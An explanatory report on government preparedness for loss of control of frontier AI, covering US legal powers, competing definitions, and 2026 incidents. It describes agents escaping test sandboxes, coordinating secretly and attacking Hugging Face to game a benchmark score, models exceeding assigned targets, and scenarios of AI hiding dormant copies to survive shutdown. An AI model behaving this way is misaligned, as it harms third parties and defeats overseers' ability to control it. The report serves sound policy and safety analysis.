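# Government preparedness for loss of control of frontier AI, and the dispute over US federal review

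## How frontier AI is built and tested, and how the US government can act on it

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in the United States. Loss of control occurs when such a system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct it. Preparedness is a government's ability to foresee, detect, stop and recover from that emergency, with the legal powers and staff to do so. The main federal safeguard in the United States is a voluntary review of new models before release, which President Donald Trump established in June 2026 through Executive Order 14409. Critics consider the review too thin and too slow, and some campaigners want to halt frontier development, at least temporarily.

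### Training a model and running it

A frontier model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training sets the weights. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer feeds the model an enormous amount of text and other data, has it predict each next fragment, and adjusts the weights after every batch to make the correct prediction slightly more probable. The developer doesn't program the resulting abilities by hand, so it finds out what the model can do by testing it. This is why much of the argument over government review concerns tests.

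An outsider could learn the size of a training run before pretraining begins. Engineers count training computation in floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications), and a common rule of thumb is six operations per weight per fragment of text. A model with a trillion weights and 17 trillion fragments of training text therefore takes about 10²⁶ operations. Lawmakers like to use such figures as thresholds because a company can calculate them in advance. The governance consultant Michelle De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, notes that the previous federal threshold was 10²⁶ and that the EU AI Act has one of 10²⁵.

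Reinforcement learning usually follows. The developer gives the model tasks, such as a programming exercise with an automatic check, lets it make many attempts, scores each one, and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Training rewards only the score, so if the model finds a way to raise it that the developer never intended, training strengthens that behaviour too. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gains in capability increasingly come from such "post-training" techniques, although larger pretraining runs still help. This makes compute thresholds a weaker tripwire, because post-training can need little computation. De Mooy points out that it can change what a model can do without pushing it over any compute threshold.

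Running the finished model is called inference. The weights stay fixed, and each request uses computing power. Using more of it, for instance on longer intermediate reasoning before the answer, often improves the result. The same model can therefore fail a task with little computing power and pass it with more, so a test result holds only for the computing power and tools the testers allowed.

### Agents, isolation and evaluations

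An agent is an AI model that takes actions through tools, such as running code or using websites, over many steps. A program gives the model a goal and a description of the available tools. The model writes a command, the program runs it on a computer and returns the result, and the model writes the next command. This continues until the model finishes or someone ends the process. What an agent can affect depends on its permissions, meaning the files, accounts and network connections it can reach. Control is usually easy because the operator can revoke the permissions or end the process. It becomes hard if the operator does not notice a problem in time, or if the agent has already started something on machines that the operator does not run.

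Developers therefore test agents in isolated environments, often called sandboxes, which have no internet access or only narrow, filtered access. This isolation can fail. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had breached Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform, during an internal evaluation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026).

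An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. It needs a set of tasks, an environment and a scoring rule, and usually many attempts at each task, because a model's output varies from run to run. Some evaluations measure capability, such as whether a model can find and exploit a flaw in a piece of software. Others measure behaviour, such as whether the model exploits the flaw when it has the chance but nobody asked it to. In red-teaming, testers try to make the model or its safeguards fail, as an adversary would. A high capability score is fairly solid evidence that a model has an ability, but a low score is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the testers may have failed to bring the ability out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, which also weakens the evidence from a low score.

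### Where an outsider can look

Once a version of a model works well enough, the company's own staff start to use it. During this internal deployment, the model may write the company's code or run its experiments, with access to its systems, while few people outside know it exists. The company decides whether any outsiders see this stage, and some have. In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published an account of red-teaming the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites this work. A more lasting arrangement would be an embedded evaluator, an independent examiner who works inside the company with nearly the same access as an employee.

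Government testers mostly come in later, shortly before release. In May 2026 the US Commerce Department's testing centre (then called CAISI, now CAISSI) announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers put safeguards into training, deployment and later monitoring so that the others still protect if one fails, a strategy the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls defence-in-depth. Testing only the protected model shows whether those safeguards hold at the time, but much less about what the model could do without them, so developers frequently give the centre a version with reduced safeguards or none.

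The developer may next release the model to a limited group of partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure who want to repair their software before attackers get a similar model. The window for federal review under Trump's order lasts up to 30 days and falls just before this step. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had a two-week restricted rollout in the summer of 2026. In August, De Mooy estimated that roughly 100 organisations had early access, under unpublished criteria.

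A company can release a model to the public in two ways. It can keep the weights on servers it controls and sell access, which lets it monitor how people use the model, change it or withdraw it. Or it can publish the weights, after which anyone can run and modify the model and nobody can recall it. Outsiders can examine a model most freely once its weights are published, because they need no agreement with its maker. The testing centre's page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released with open weights in June 2026.

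Government access to a model is easiest after release and hardest during training and internal use. This is awkward for a government worried about loss of control, because a model can already act as an agent in those early stages. The Hugging Face breach, for example, involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

### What the government can compel

How much of this a government can insist on seeing depends on the legal instrument it uses. A statute passed by Congress has the most force. Within constitutional limits, it can require a private company to hold a licence, submit a model for testing, report an incident or keep a means of shutting a system down, and it can set penalties. For example, the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representative Ted Lieu introduced in July 2026, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems after certain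 incidents, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, Broadband Breakfast reports. The bill was still in committee in late November. Lawmakers had reached no clear consensus on what a final AI law should contain, according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, although several states have begun to pass their own laws.

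A valid agency rule ranks below a statute but binds companies just as firmly. An agency may write one only where Congress has given it the authority. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026) describes the usual process. The agency publishes a proposal and names its legal basis, takes public comments (typically for at least 30 days), responds to them, and publishes a final rule that generally takes effect no sooner than 30 days later. White House budget officials review significant rules. An agency can skip notice and comment where they would be impracticable or contrary to the public interest, or where the matter is a military or foreign affairs function. Even then, the agency still needs authority from Congress, and a court can strike down a rule that exceeds it.

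The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November 2026, follows the usual division of labour between Congress and federal agencies. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, Congress would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to certain models before release, and the Commerce Department would write the detailed regulations.

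An executive order is a written directive from the president, primarily to the president's own subordinates. The president can use one to have an agency design a test or make the government's computers more secure, but has less power to direct companies this way. According to *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), an order has legal effect only if its authority comes from an act of Congress or the Constitution.

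The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In 1952 President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to keep a strike from interrupting production during the Korean War. The Supreme Court held the order unconstitutional. Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion supplied the test that courts have used since. A president has the most power when he acts with Congress's authorisation. If Congress has neither granted nor denied the authority, he is in a "zone of twilight" and must rely on his own powers. If he acts against Congress's expressed or implied will, his power is at its lowest. Jackson put Truman in this last category because Congress had already legislated on seizures and Truman had not used the methods it provided.

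A president who required companies to get a federal licence before releasing a frontier model would have to rely on his own constitutional powers over defence and foreign affairs, because Congress has passed no statute setting up such a scheme. Truman relied on his own powers when he seized the steel mills, and he lost in the Supreme Court even though the country was fighting the Korean War. The president's case would be weaker if Congress had voted against licensing. Trump's order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), does not attempt to require licences. Section 3(c) rules out reading the order's review provisions as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

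Congress has given the president some powers that bind companies. The Defense Production Act lets him require firms to put national defence contracts first and allocate materials, services and facilities. Trump used it in 2020, Richards recalls, to keep meat and poultry plants running in the pandemic. De Mooy mentions the act as a possible way to force companies into the review, but nobody has yet tested that use. The government can also stop a product, at least for a while, through export controls. In the summer of 2026 the administration used an export-control order to shut down access to Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days. But export controls govern who may receive a technology, and they do not in themselves require a company to show an examiner what a model is doing inside the company's own network.

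Orders are also easy to undo. On January 20, 2025, President Trump rescinded President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

A voluntary agreement has the least force, because a company can decline to sign it or withdraw later. By May 2026 Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic all had testing agreements with the Commerce Department's centre, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. In September six technology executives signed a voluntary accord with Trump on internal and external audits. Companies still face pressure to take part. The government had just switched off one firm's product, and De Mooy thinks the companies probably expect resisting to hurt them more than complying. But this pressure is a poor substitute for a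 duty because it varies with who holds office, and the Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part.

### The bodies involved

The Commerce Department's testing centre has had three names. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became CAISI in June 2025. The present name matches an order of September 2026 in which, as TechRadar's *'Yes, we will make that change'* explains, Trump told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". It and four other bodies have the main parts in what governments do about frontier models:

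- CAISSI, part of the standards agency NIST, runs unclassified evaluations under voluntary agreements, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.
- The National Security Agency (NSA) is the Defense Department's signals-intelligence agency, and its director decides which models count as "covered" under Executive Order 14409.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, issues binding directives on the cyber defence of civilian federal networks.
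- UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tests frontier models and houses the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report.
- The EU AI Office, in the European Commission, supervises developers of general-purpose models under the EU AI Act, a binding law.

Suppose that late on a Saturday, an AI agent inside an American company's network starts disobeying its operators' instructions and hiding it. The model is months from release, so no federal review has begun. Mandatory incident reporting is still only a proposal in Congress, according to WPXI, so someone at the company has to notice the problem and decide to call the government. An official then has to find a legal power that applies, and the order has to reach people who can still carry it out. The underlying question in the dispute over federal review is whether all of this could happen while the system can still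 be stopped.

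## What loss of control means and how it is framed

Whether the agent on that Saturday night has caused a "loss of control" depends on whose definition the official uses. Some definitions apply as soon as operators can no longer rely on the agent to follow instructions. Others apply only if regaining control would be extremely costly or somebody is hurt. The choice of definition affects what a company must report and to whom, and explains some of the disagreement about whether loss of control has already happened.

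### What the definitions require

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term "loss of control" for cases in which AI systems operate "outside of anyone's control" and people could regain control only at extreme cost, or not at all. The previous year's *International AI Safety Report* referred to "no clear path to regaining control". In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, a study from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) pointed out that this wording left it unclear whether a case would count if recovery were possible but very costly. The 2026 report's definition includes such cases, while *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still uses "no clear path".

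The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which guides companies in complying with the AI Act, defines loss of control much more broadly than the *International AI Safety Report* does. Its definition, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) reproduces, covers risks from people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This breadth comes largely from the word "reliably". Stix and colleagues argue that a model that cheats on a test arguably meets this definition already. They also cite a coding agent that wiped a company's production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. Neither case would meet the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition, because people could easily take back control.

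The low bar makes more sense given that the Code tells developers which risks to assess in advance. Loss of control is one of four risks they must always assess, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. In a statement about the Code's safety chapter on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the drafters say they assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to comply.

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, attaches a reporting duty to loss of control without defining it. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), lists "critical safety incidents" that a frontier developer must report to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery. Three of them matter here:

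- Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury.
- A model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk.
- Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The statute's examples include a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", but the threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

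If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. If an agent quietly took over part of its developer's network and hurt nobody, the incident would probably be reportable only under the deception clause, and the developer would be the first to judge whether that clause applies.

A federal bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal has perhaps the broadest definition of loss of control. As Stix and colleagues quote it, the term includes a system that departs from its operators' rules or works beyond the scope they intended. The list ends with unpredictable behaviour "so as to be harmful to humanity". If this harm condition applies to every item, the definition covers very little that has happened so far, but if it applies only to the last, the definition covers a large share of the mistakes that AI agents make every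 day.

### Grades of severity

A yes-or-no definition is of limited use to an official deciding how strongly to respond, so Stix and colleagues tried to grade loss of control by degree. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to estimate economic damage. They plotted these by severity (how many people the event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm).

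Stix and colleagues score damage of *D* dollars as 100 × log₁₀(*D*) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴), so the largest estimate, $550 trillion, scores 100. A score of 62, or about $1.4 billion, separates "deviation" from loss of control that could threaten national security. In a 2011 exercise, the Department of Homeland Security and other agencies set $1 billion as the point at which a cyberattack on data became a national-level event, and Stix and colleagues adjusted that amount for inflation to get their threshold.

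The smallest of the 12 scenarios involves damage of about $30 billion, which scores 71. All of them are therefore national emergencies or worse, and the "deviation" part of the graph is empty. The graph also has a more serious weakness. Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for both axes, so it can't distinguish a short disaster from a milder one that drags on. Their verbal descriptions are more useful than the scores. Together with other work, they suggest four situations that call for different responses:

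- **A bounded containment failure.** A system gets past the limits its operators set, and people stop it by ordinary means, such as revoking its credentials. If the harm is small, this is what Stix and colleagues call deviation.
- **A lasting loss that people can still reverse.** The system keeps operating against their wishes, and stopping it takes drastic measures, such as shutting down networks or data centres. Confusingly, Stix and colleagues call this "bounded loss of control".
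- **An irreversible loss.** Nobody can regain control. Stix and colleagues give human extinction as their example, but Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, notes that people could also survive in a world where they no longer matter much.
- **A gradual handover.** People and institutions delegate more and more decisions to AI systems until they can't practically take them back. No system has to disobey anyone.

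Researchers disagree about whether the gradual handover counts as loss of control. The Singapore Consensus includes it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls it "passive" loss of control and leaves it out of its main discussion. Gruetzemacher classes it as an "accidental" loss, along with cases where automated systems interact too fast for people to intervene. He contrasts these with "adversarial" losses, in which an AI system works against the people trying to stop it.

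*Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect loss of control from public information, treats loss of control as a matter of degree. It reports that the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, uses warning levels from 0 to 5. It also notes that even a chatbot that gets past a guardrail technically counts as loss of control. That definition is probably too broad to be useful to an emergency planner.

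### How misuse differs

In misuse, a person wants the harmful result and the AI system helps. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, tested this in spring 2026 and released its findings on November 18. Investigators covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok once each. Two tests involved a mass-casualty attack with explosives, and two involved an attack on the electrical grid. All four chatbots' safeguards responded at some point, such as by refusing requests or suspending accounts. The investigators still got usable information from each chatbot in under 12 hours, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*.

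GAO consulted experts and judged the attack plans from its chatbot tests largely viable. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* reports that the plans contained errors, including inaccurate maps and a proposed date that didn't match any scheduled event. Four tests are too few for statistical conclusions. Anthropic questioned whether the chatbots offered any advantage over an ordinary internet search, a comparison GAO had not made. The tests are good evidence that a determined user could get around the safeguards of the time, but weak evidence of how much more dangerous this made the user.

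GAO's Kevin Walsh said the test results show that the products are "not fully in the control of the companies that are operating them", according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. He has a point, but the investigators still controlled the products, since they chose the goal and could have stopped at any time. This is why the *International AI Safety Report 2026* refers to "anyone's control". A definition based on the developer's control could count every successful trick by a user as loss of control.

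The remedies differ as well. A company can respond to misuse by monitoring accounts, and the police can look for the user. These measures do little about an agent acting on nobody's behalf. Misuse and loss of control overlap if someone releases an agent to undermine human control. This starts as misuse and becomes loss of control once that person can't stop the agent.

### The incidents of 2026

The best-documented case is the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was running internal cybersecurity evaluations of several models with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. An unreleased research model was mainly responsible.

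Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour from July 7 to 13 only. METR's account, published on August 26, describes about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated but exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

Accounts of the agents' goal differ somewhat. A July article in Fortune (2026) describes them searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to a benchmark test. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation was scored. In both accounts the agents were pursuing a better score, and there is no sign that they wanted to cause damage. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That is somewhat reassuring about the agents' aims, but it also means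 that an ordinary test assignment was enough to produce a real attack.

People did regain control, though OpenAI was slow to understand what had happened. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI's technical report dates the company's discovery to July 20. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), by the software developer Simon Willison, says OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that they had already been revoked. The behaviour behind the attack had first emerged more than two months earlier, according to *OpenAI*, CyberScoop's coverage of the technical report. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs of models breaking out of their test environments, and that the agents also reached other outside systems.

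On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, Anadolu Agency reported. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. The evaluations dated back to April, so the public may have learned of the first breach more than three months after it happened.

UK AISI has produced evidence using simulated targets. In September it reported on a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the company's cyber safeguards switched off. According to The Next Web, the model completed an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its assignment, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. No loss of control occurred, but the rates show how often a model oversteps its task, which a single real incident cannot. According to Dubach's *The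 OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI has also acknowledged other incidents involving UK AISI and the security company Irregular, and describes them as separate from the Hugging Face attack.

The Hugging Face attack fits the EU Code's definition fairly easily, since OpenAI could not reliably direct its agents. It doesn't fit the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, because regaining control was neither impossible nor extremely costly. California's law is harder to apply. Nobody has reported injuries or damage anywhere near $1 billion, so the attack could qualify only under the deception clause. It is debatable whether an unauthorised message board counts as deceiving the developer, and whether it "materially" increased catastrophic risk. Under the four-part division above, the attack and Anthropic's breaches look like bounded containment failures.

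### From incidents to catastrophe

People who expect far worse are mostly worried about the same behaviour in more capable systems. Their argument has four premises:

1. AI systems will become able to act on their own for long periods and to resist attempts to stop them.
2. Some of these systems will pursue goals that conflict with their instructions.
3. Human oversight will fail to catch this in time.
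4. People will then be unable to recover control.

**Capability.** Recent trends support the first premise quite strongly. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that this horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR calculated a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024, although later estimates by UK AISI and Anthropic are closer to four months. By May, METR put one Anthropic model's horizon at at least 16 hours for a 50% success rate, which is about the longest that METR's current tasks can measure.

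This is still some way short of an agent that can survive outside a controlled environment. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power, and agents could not combine the relevant skills over long periods in real environments. The Hugging Face attack five months later combined several of those skills against a real company for a few days.

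Training can give an AI system a goal that only resembles the intended one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. In another experiment, training on human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but did not make the answers more accurate.

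These examples are harmless, so the argument that loss of control could be dangerous also relies on the theory of instrumental convergence, which holds that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and less interference. If so, a sufficiently goal-directed system might resist shutdown even if nobody trained it to value its own survival.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, checked how well experiments support this picture. They rated 19 studies on whether each test measured what it claimed to measure, covered the whole of it, and would carry over to real use. They sorted the results under eight properties that could contribute to loss of control:

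| Property | Rating of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Strategic deception, reward hacking, self-preservation, agency, goal misgeneralisation, persuasion | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Speculative (the two studies conflict) |
| Situational awareness | Weakly implausible |

Reward hacking means scoring well by a route the developer didn't intend, and situational awareness includes a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. On situational awareness, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Uuk and colleagues, who concede that their rating is unusually sensitive to how strictly they score the studies. They also had trouble separating a model's knowledge of itself from facts it had memorised.

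**Oversight.** The summer's events strengthened this premise the most. OpenAI missed the signs despite having more than two months of warning and a direct interest in noticing them. No team of people could have read 70,000 messages and files as the agents exchanged them, so oversight at that scale depends on other software. Training against bad behaviour may not solve the problem either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that penalising it can lead models to produce outputs that evade the monitoring. Competition also gives companies a reason to cut back on safeguards that are slow or expensive.

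The evidence is thinnest for **failed recovery**. Gruetzemacher describes how recovery could fail. An adversarial system might leave dormant copies of itself on scattered devices and restart once the emergency measures end. Leaders might hesitate to shut down power or networks because doing so would hurt so many people. This is plausible enough to plan for, but the Hugging Face attack ended without anything like this, and the agents involved weren't trying to survive.

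Catastrophe by this route requires all four premises, so fairly small disagreements about each one produce a large disagreement about the overall risk. Someone who gives every premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, arrives at about 41%, while someone who gives each 50% arrives at about 6%. These numbers are only illustrative, but they help explain why well-informed people's estimates differ so much. Even a 6% chance would justify a lot of preparation if the outcome could be human extinction. The calculation leaves out a gradual handover, which doesn't need the second premise because people can give control to systems that do exactly as they are told.

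### The case against alarm

**The incidents were configuration errors in tests.** OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards and left flaws in shared infrastructure, and Anthropic's evaluations were misconfigured. Testers had also given the models hacking tasks, so the models' hacking is not so surprising. On this view, the lesson is to build better sandboxes.

Better sandboxes would help, and the incidents are weak evidence of how often a public model with all its safeguards would behave this way. But the objection explains the agents' escape better than their attack on Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to carry out. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI itself concluded that alignment had failed as much as security. Developers also have to keep running tests with reduced safeguards to find out what their models can do, so configuration errors will recur with more capable models.

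**AI is an ordinary technology.** The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that powerful inventions change the world only as fast as people and organisations adopt them, which usually takes decades. They argue that institutions therefore have time to adapt, and can refuse to give AI systems authority over anything dangerous. The Hugging Face attack offers this view some support, because the company noticed an intruder, cut off its access and published what it knew, much as it might have done with human attackers.

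However, slow adoption protects only against systems that must be adopted before they can do harm. OpenAI's agents did their damage from inside the company's network, using a model that had no outside customers. An agent can still target a hospital or power company that is cautious about using AI. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument seems to apply better to a gradual handover, which depends on institutions giving up decisions, than to an escape from a laboratory.

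**The warnings are inflated.** Much of the evidence comes from contrived experiments, some of which told a model to pursue a goal no matter what. Uuk and colleagues found no study whose results they could confidently extend to real use. They also suspect that their sample overrepresents striking results, because null results get less attention. Words such as "scheming" make it easy to read human motives into text that a model produced under artificial conditions. If officials hear "loss of control" every time an agent breaks a rule, they may stop listening, which Stix and colleagues compare to crying wolf.

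This criticism of the experiments is fair, but it is weaker against the overall concern. Uuk and colleagues use "weakly plausible" to rate the quality of the evidence, not to assign a low probability, and the rating covers only systems available up to mid-2025. They add that responsible researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous abilities under realistic conditions. A sceptic could reasonably object that this makes the claim hard to refute. The 2026 breaches help answer this objection because they happened on real systems and were not staged by researchers. They are good evidence that agents will overstep their instructions and that developers can fail to notice, but not that people would be unable to stop the agents.

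### Which agency each framing points to

An incident can fit more than one description. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) illustrates this with a rocket launch on a cold morning, evidently that of the space shuttle *Challenger*. The fault lay in a seal that couldn't cope with the cold if the decision to launch was sound, and with the people who made that decision if it was not. The Hugging Face attack was likewise a failure both to secure a network and to train models that stay within their task. The failure that officials emphasise will affect who takes charge.

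If loss of control is treated as a **security breach**, it falls to the cyber agencies and the police. In the United States, that would mainly be CISA and federal law enforcement, with the NSA supplying technical knowledge. These agencies are used to finding intruders and closing off their access. But CISA's binding directives don't apply to the private company where the agent is running. Investigators looking for a culprit with a motive would also struggle with a case involving 700 agents trying to improve a test score.

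Treating loss of control as an **accident** calls for incident reports, an inquiry into causes and safety rules for the whole industry. California has given the reporting role to its Office of Emergency Services. CAISSI is the closest federal fit on technical grounds, but it depends on voluntary agreements. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit-breakers for accidental loss of control, similar to trading halts on stock exchanges and emergency shutdowns at nuclear reactors. A regulator would have to decide in advance what triggers them.

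An **existential threat** is a matter for the president and the national security agencies. Gruetzemacher argues that only they could approve the escalating measures, up to cutting power, that an adversarial system would require. Congress has not settled on a lead department. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would have the Department of Energy evaluate the likelihood of loss of control, while Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would give shutdown powers to Homeland Security. A gradual handover of control doesn't clearly fall to any of these authorities, because it has no definite point at which it becomes an emergency.

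The first label given to an incident may also be wrong. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was working with Hugging Face on a "security incident during model evaluation". Five weeks later, it concluded that alignment had failed as well. A government that chose its lead agency based on the first announcement would have sent network defenders, and might not have asked for people who study how models behave.

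## What preparedness requires and what governments have in place

Besides choosing a lead agency, a government has to ensure that the official who takes charge on that Saturday night learns about the agent in time to act and has some means of stopping it. Writers on AI emergencies divide this work differently. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, lists awareness of emerging risks, policymaking that can adapt to them, and readiness to manage incidents. Gruetzemacher, whose framework begins once a system is outside human control, separates response (containing and neutralising the system) from resilience (infrastructure and institutions that limit the harm). *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of the US federal government, draws on counter-terrorism and pandemic planning, where officials prepare for threats whose nature and timing they can't predict.

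Between them, these works point to five things that a government needs:

1. Warning that a dangerous system is coming or is already misbehaving.
2. A duty on companies to report incidents, with a deadline and a recipient who can do something about them.
3. Legal power to stop a system, including one that its developer hasn't released.
4. People and technical means to use that power, such as staff who can analyse a model quickly and a shutdown mechanism that works.
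5. Rehearsed recovery, so that hospitals, banks and power companies can keep going without the affected systems.

The first four depend heavily on one another. To respond to an incident, officials need both a report of it and the authority to act, for example by ordering a shutdown. Recovery is more independent, because a backup power supply helps regardless of what caused the blackout.

### What planners and exercises have found

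*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, found gaps in most of these areas. Governments, companies and researchers don't agree on which abilities could lead to loss of control, or on the best warning signs. Detection relies mainly on developers testing and monitoring their own models, with little independent checking. Companies' safety frameworks differ on when to escalate a problem, and there is no clear threshold for treating an incident as an emergency. Firewalls, malware detection and other ordinary security tools may not contain a capable system, especially one that has gained control of substantial resources before anyone notices.

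Somani and colleagues recommend a shared definition of loss of control, escalation procedures that developers practise regularly, and protected channels for whistleblowers. They also want governments to consider mandatory incident reporting. The warning signs that OpenAI missed before the Hugging Face attack support the recommendation on escalation in particular. However, the main recommendations leave containment measures to developers and researchers, and don't include a government power to switch a system off.

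*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a crisis simulation that RAND has also run, called "Robot Insurgency". RAND held four two-hour runs over two months from spring 2025. Participants played the senior officials of the National Security Council and had to recommend a response to the president. About a third of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, including several who had held very senior posts. The others were analysts from RAND and other research organisations.

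The scenario opens with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and utilities that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the game, participants learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack, have spread through networks worldwide, and have started taking control of factories. The agents don't communicate, and their motives are unknown.

Participants' preferred response depended mostly on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI agent had done it, they wanted to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks. Doing both would be very hard, so participants in all four runs wanted a faster way to trace an AI-enabled attack to its source. They also looked for steps that would make sense in either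 case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

All four groups wanted to shut down selected machines and infrastructure but doubted that the government could. They didn't know which systems were most vulnerable, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. Some thought that shutdown switches would have to be physical, because an attacker might compromise a software switch. Two groups raised concerns about security and civil rights if the government had switches in many products. One group noted that officials might not be able to trust their own phones and computers while coordinating the shutdown.

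The exercise is weak evidence about how hard a rogue agent would be to stop. Its designers decided in advance that the agents would spread worldwide by the second turn, so the participants' pessimism partly reflects the script. No one tested a real shutdown or checked whether a warning would have reached these officials. The exercise is better evidence about planning, because people with experience of the relevant jobs could not identify a plan to follow and told the researchers that the country hadn't done the thinking needed to write one. Attribution has since been a problem in a real case too. OpenAI realised that Hugging Face's intruder was its own only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

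### Four governments compared

The table applies the five parts to the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and China.

| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Voluntary federal testing; risk summaries to California | Voluntary testing by UK AISI | Mandatory risk assessment by developers | State oversight of AI services |
| Duty to report | State laws only | No frontier AI duty | Serious incidents go to the AI Office | General cyber-incident rules |
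| Power to stop | Export controls, on disputed legal grounds | General emergency powers | Commission can restrict or recall a model | Regulators can suspend a service |
| People and means | CAISSI, NSA and CISA, with company help | UK AISI, with company help | AI Office | State cyber agencies |
| Rehearsed recovery | Research exercises; no dedicated plan | General civil-emergency planning | Mostly left to member states | Emergency planning that names AI |

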